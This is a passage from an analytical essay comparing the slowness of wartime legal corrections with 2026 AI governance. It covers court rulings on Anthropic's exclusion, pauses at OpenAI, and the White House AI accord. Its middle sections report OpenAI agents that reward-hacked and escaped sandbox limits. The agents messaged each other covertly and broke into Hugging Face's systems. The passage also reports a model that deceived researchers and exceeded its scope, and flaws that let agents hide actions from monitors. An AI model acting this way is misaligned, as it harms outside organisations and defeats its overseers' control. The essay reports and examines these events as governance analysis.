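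Legislation explains part of the pattern. In *Korematsu*, the 1944 case on the exclusion of Japanese Americans, Congress had made it a crime to disobey the army's orders, so the government had the authorisation that Truman later lacked. Black wrote the majority opinion in both *Korematsu* and the steel case. He accepted the removal of citizens from their homes but rejected the seizure of steel mills, so it is hard to attribute the difference to greater courage or concern for liberty in 1952. The two 2026 rulings also depended heavily on what Congress had written. Hegseth won under the law that covers "any person" and lost under the one that requires an adversary.

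That explanation is incomplete, because the judges also disagreed about retaliation and fair procedure, which do not depend on the word "adversary". Public opinion may also matter. William Rehnquist, Jackson's law clerk in 1952 and later chief justice, thought public opposition to Truman had considerably influenced the Court. Party alone does not explain the result in Washington, since Katsas and his colleague Neomi Rao are Trump appointees, but Henderson, who dissented, was also appointed by a Republican.

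Judges usually defer to the executive on military matters because mistakes could kill people and generals know more about battlefields. The first reason still applies to AI, but knowing battlefields doesn't tell a general how Claude will behave. Michael called Claude a "black box", and even the company that trained it can't fully predict its answers. Lin recognized that the same was true of every developer's models, so it gave the government no reason to single out Anthropic. Judges have less reason to defer to the executive about a model than about a military operation, and the dispute involved both.

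Fast progress in AI may push judges the other way. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas said at the hearing that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today". If he is right, evidence about the current model settles little, and a court has to rely on someone's prediction about the next one. Lin's answer is that the Pentagon decides when to install each new model and can test it first, so a worry about future models does not justify acting without a hearing.

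The courts were also slower than in 1952. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman 55 days after the seizure. Lin issued her final ruling 177 days after the March designations, and the D.C. Circuit ruled 206 days after them. Lin's provisional order protected Anthropic from some of the measures in the meantime, but the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit later upheld was in force throughout. By September, judges were ruling on a decision that Hegseth had made a month before Anthropic announced Mythos.

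A narrower version of the prediction fits these cases better. Courts tend to defer when the executive can cite a broad statute and is choosing what its own departments will use, but they are less willing to defer when the executive punishes a company across the rest of the economy or cannot show that Congress gave it the power. A rehearing could still change the first of these claims, which rests on two judges' reading of one word.

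Even this version covers only disputes that reach a court. No judge reviewed Anthropic's original choice of limits, or any other developer's decision to accept the Pentagon's terms. A company that agrees has nothing to sue over, and the people its models will be used to watch, advise or target usually have no contract to enforce.

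## The summer of 2026: autonomous agents, pauses and the speed of correction

The D.C. Circuit took 206 days to rule on Anthropic's exclusion. Governments have usually taken much longer to undo wartime decisions, but AI developers released several stronger models while the court was deciding. Correction may be getting faster outside the courts. In July, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into another company's systems. In less than six weeks, OpenAI found out, halted its most advanced training, changed its procedures and restarted its largest training run.

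### Wartime correction lags

| Decision | Correction | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Sedition Act, 16 May 1918 | Repeal, 13 December 1920 | 31 months |
| Roosevelt's order on Japanese Americans, 19 February 1942 | Army revokes the exclusion, 17 December 1944 | 34 months |
| The same order | Apology and payments, 10 August 1988 | 558 months |

The Sedition Act made it a crime to use "disloyal, profane, scurrilous, or abusive language" about the American government, flag or armed forces in wartime. The resolution repealing it became law on 3 March 1921, nearly 34 months after the Act passed, though histories usually date the repeal to December 1920. Repeal didn't free people already in prison. The Socialist leader Eugene Debs, who was serving ten years for a speech against the war, stayed there until President Harding released him in December 1921.

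The United States ended the exclusion of Japanese Americans while it was still fighting Japan, but an election delayed the decision. In May 1944 the War Department told Roosevelt's cabinet that it no longer saw a military need for the exclusion, but Roosevelt put off ending it until he had won a fourth term in November. The army announced the change a day before the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not keep holding a citizen it accepted was loyal. About seven of the 34 months were therefore due to reluctance, and a faster procedure would not have shortened that delay.

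### How far AI moves in 34 months

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. A measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, shows how fast AI is advancing by comparison. It estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with 50% success, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), says that this length doubles roughly every four months. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), found nearly the same rate when requiring 80% success.

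At that rate, task length would double 8.5 times in the 34 months that the exclusion lasted:

34 ÷ 4 = 8.5

2⁸·⁵ ≈ 360

The successor to a model that could manage one-hour tasks would be able to manage nine weeks of full-time work. This result depends heavily on the doubling time, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts at 89 days for the trend since 2024 and about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

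| Doubling time | Doublings in 34 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11.6 | about 3,200 times |
| 4 months | 8.5 | about 360 times |
| 7 months | 4.9 | about 29 times |

Even the lowest of these figures is a large change, but the measure has serious limits. Most of METR's tasks involve software and have clear right answers, unlike most of what officials or judges do. A model that fails half the time is also of little use for work that nobody checks. METR calls its estimates above 16 hours unreliable, because its current test has too few tasks that long. The trend also can't continue indefinitely. If it lasted 46 years, as long as it took for the apology to come, task length would grow by a factor with more than forty digits. Finally, task length doesn't measure which values a model has.

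The speed of a court or legislature is easier to compare with the pace of new model releases, since each release may make the evidence under review out of date. At least four models set high marks on prominent tests in the 206 days before the D.C. Circuit ruled in Anthropic's case, or about one every seven weeks. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and METR estimated that the model could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, the best score in the spring was half a percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. Claude Opus 5.5 came out three days before the ruling and topped the general index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

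### From the first missed sign to the restart

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran many copies of a model as separate agents, which were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but they got around both restrictions. Agents stuck on the hardest tasks looked for answers in other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this as reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way the developer did not intend.

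The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents had already got the required answer by cheating. They kept going because they had read about a stricter version of the test and wrongly assumed that OpenAI was using it, so the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
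|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for others on a shared internal service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 4–8 July | The service fails, staff rebuild it, and the tests resume |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI gets an alert, stops the tests and discloses its part |
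| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside organisations publish reports |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | A research model reaches the internet, and OpenAI pauses again |
| Late September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |
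| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI had plenty of warning before the alert of 19 July, which came 68 days after the first note. The staff who dealt with the failed service in July didn't know what their colleagues had seen in May. The July repair happened to delete the agents' messages, but the agents had found another way to communicate by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several missed signs of this kind.

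Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, contained it itself, and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI came forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. OpenAI's alert came six days after the main break-in, which is quick for an institution, but the agents had needed only about four days.

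One exchange in the agents' messages resembles a small emergency order. An agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and it stopped. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued. Other agents declined to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. So a deadline and a claim of authority could overcome a trained limit in one copy of a model while other copies still followed it.

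### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had already paused one model that year for similar reasons. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff withdrew internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways the company's tests had missed. The staff wrote new tests based on those failures.

The response to the Hugging Face attack was much larger. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that ran code for its training, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports. It locked away the weights of the research model that had led the attack. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers continued, according to Fortune (2026).

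OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the new rules. Automated monitors now check all training and testing in which the strongest models use tools, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a problem. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. OpenAI had similar monitors before July, but they did not run on these tests. The company estimates that the monitoring system in use by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

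OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it puts around its public models made the agents over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. A model's behaviour can change a great deal while its weights stay the same, much as Japan reinterpreted Article 9 without changing the text.

OpenAI also changed its training, and began rewarding models for stopping or asking for clarification when a task was impossible. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test, based on the July tasks, that gave models the chance to go for forbidden targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 56% of trials, and Astra did so in none. Outsiders have reason to be cautious about this result, because OpenAI designed the test, ran it and decided that the safeguards were good enough.

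On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its own safety rules. Those rules required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level and judged it safe enough to release, with its most advanced hacking abilities open only to a small group of testers. The company had a commercial reason to proceed, since Fortune (2026) reports that it sees sales of AI for defence against cyberattacks as a critical source of revenue.

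### The second pause and what followed

On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access despite the new controls. OpenAI said it contained the incident. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause must have started on the day of the incident. OpenAI took less than a day to react, compared with 68 days in the spring and summer.

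A week later OpenAI cancelled its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI's milder explanation was that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done. Four weeks earlier OpenAI had presented staying within scope as Astra's great improvement, so a correction in one model had not carried over well enough to the next.

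Before resuming training in October, OpenAI cut its research models off from the internet and set teams of agents to try to escape. They succeeded through previously unknown flaws, which the company then fixed. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, the two organisations that had published the outside report on the July attack, disclosed more weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

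OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after giving up on its predecessor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

### Requests for a slower pace

A week after OpenAI's disclosure in July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists. The programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324 signatories.

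The signatories asked only that the American government support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) quotes their statement that the world lacks such tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask anyone to stop or pause. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, endorses the request and infers that the signatories are terrified of what comes next. The wording is too restrained to prove that, though it is unusual for so many people to ask for a way to slow down their own industry.

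They mainly argued that no company or country can slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same fear among company leaders. OpenAI's pauses are some evidence against this, because the company stopped its most advanced training twice while its rivals carried on, and kept its customers and investors. But both pauses were short, and a company that can stop for two weeks might not be able to stop for two years.

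On 12 September Dario Amodei proposed three steps in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would cooperate globally. His company, Anthropic, committed itself only to the first, which it could take alone. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to take the first step too, and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less enthusiastic, implying in ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that companies could delay their own models when necessary, as Meta had done, without an industry-wide slowdown. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay appeared.

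President Trump rejected the idea of new guardrails. He wrote that the only one AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026).

His administration had nevertheless shown that summer that it could act within weeks to restrict who used a model. Besides putting export controls on two of Anthropic's models, it had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, as Fortune reported in its article on the letter.

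### What the White House accord binds anyone to do

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which fits on one page. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of protection that they promised to set up:

- controls on models during training and use, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other systems
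- an internal team to check that the controls work and fix any problems
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the team and the auditor

The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal enforcement mechanism. The accord's text suggests only that turning the promises into law may make sense "over time". President Biden had obtained voluntary promises from a similar group of companies in 2023.

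The promises became somewhat more specific on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" for the board committee to meet by the same date. Outsiders can at least check whether a company has hired an auditor, but each company will choose its own, and a critical report would go to the company's own board.

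A public promise can gain some legal force indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission is already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and it could perhaps treat a broken promise as deception. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which has many of the same requirements, and Illinois already requires safety audits.

American competition law is an obstacle to the most ambitious part of Amodei's plan. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development, and Crowell & Moring warn that regular meetings to set standards may raise the same concern. The companies may need Congress's permission to slow down together. Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Its members include the vice president, the Treasury secretary and Emil Michael, who negotiated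 with Anthropic for the Pentagon (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group's report is due around the beginning of February 2027.

### How much of this was correction

On a favourable reading, companies corrected their errors in weeks, whereas wartime governments took years. The comparison with internment is unfair, however, because Roosevelt intended the exclusion and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack anyone. The Mark 14 torpedo is a better comparison because nobody wanted its faults. American submarines entered the Second World War with this torpedo, which ran too deep and often failed to explode. Captains soon complained, but the navy's ordnance bureau blamed the crews, and submarines got a reliable version only in the autumn of 1943, after about 21 months. OpenAI's delay of 68 days was much shorter, even counting from a note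 that nobody could reasonably have understood at the time.

Part of the difference is that OpenAI could change software on its own computers, while the navy had to rework torpedoes and ship them across the Pacific. But the company also delayed its largest training run, accepted a lasting cost for monitoring and cancelled a model it could have sold. It published an embarrassing account of its own mistakes within six weeks, whereas proof that the government had misled the Supreme Court about Japanese Americans took about four decades to emerge. It did all this while the AI race continued. A disaster small enough to survive gave the company a reason to act at a particular time, which the race itself does not provide.

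On a less favourable reading, OpenAI corrected faults of safety and containment but did not reconsider which values its models should have or who should choose them. Most of the evidence from the autumn fits this reading. OpenAI decided what to pause, which standard the new controls had to meet and when they had met it. No outside body had to approve either restart, in August or October, and the evaluators who found weaknesses had not confirmed the repairs. In September OpenAI promised to slow or stop whenever it found a safety risk unacceptable, which leaves the company to judge its own conduct. The accord adds auditors and committees, but none of its four layers gives the public a way to influence the principles developers train their models on.

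The second reading is too strict in one respect. Setting a model's values includes setting its limits and loyalties, so OpenAI was correcting values in the full sense when it trained models to stay within their permissions and to distrust orders from other agents. But OpenAI had wanted these values all along, and the July attack showed that its training had failed to produce them. Congress, by contrast, gave up something it had deliberately chosen when it repealed the Sedition Act.

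That distinction also explains most of the difference in speed. OpenAI had strong reasons to fix agents that broke into its own systems and exposed it to lawsuits, while Roosevelt had a reason to wait until after the election. Software lets the people in charge make a correction very quickly if they want to, but they can also leave in place a value that suits them for as long as they like. Faster tools would have saved the navy many months in fixing its torpedoes, but they probably would not have shortened Japanese Americans' seven-month wait before the election.

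The deliberate choices of values made in 2026 are too recent to show much about how long such choices last. The closest thing to a test is the dispute over Anthropic's two limits, which two courts have decided differently. Hegseth's memorandum on "any lawful use" and model objectivity is about eleven months old, and the exclusion of Japanese Americans continued for nearly two years beyond that age. If the memorandum lasts as long as the exclusion did, it will be in force until November 2028. A developer that releases a new model every six months will by then have trained five or six since the memorandum was issued.
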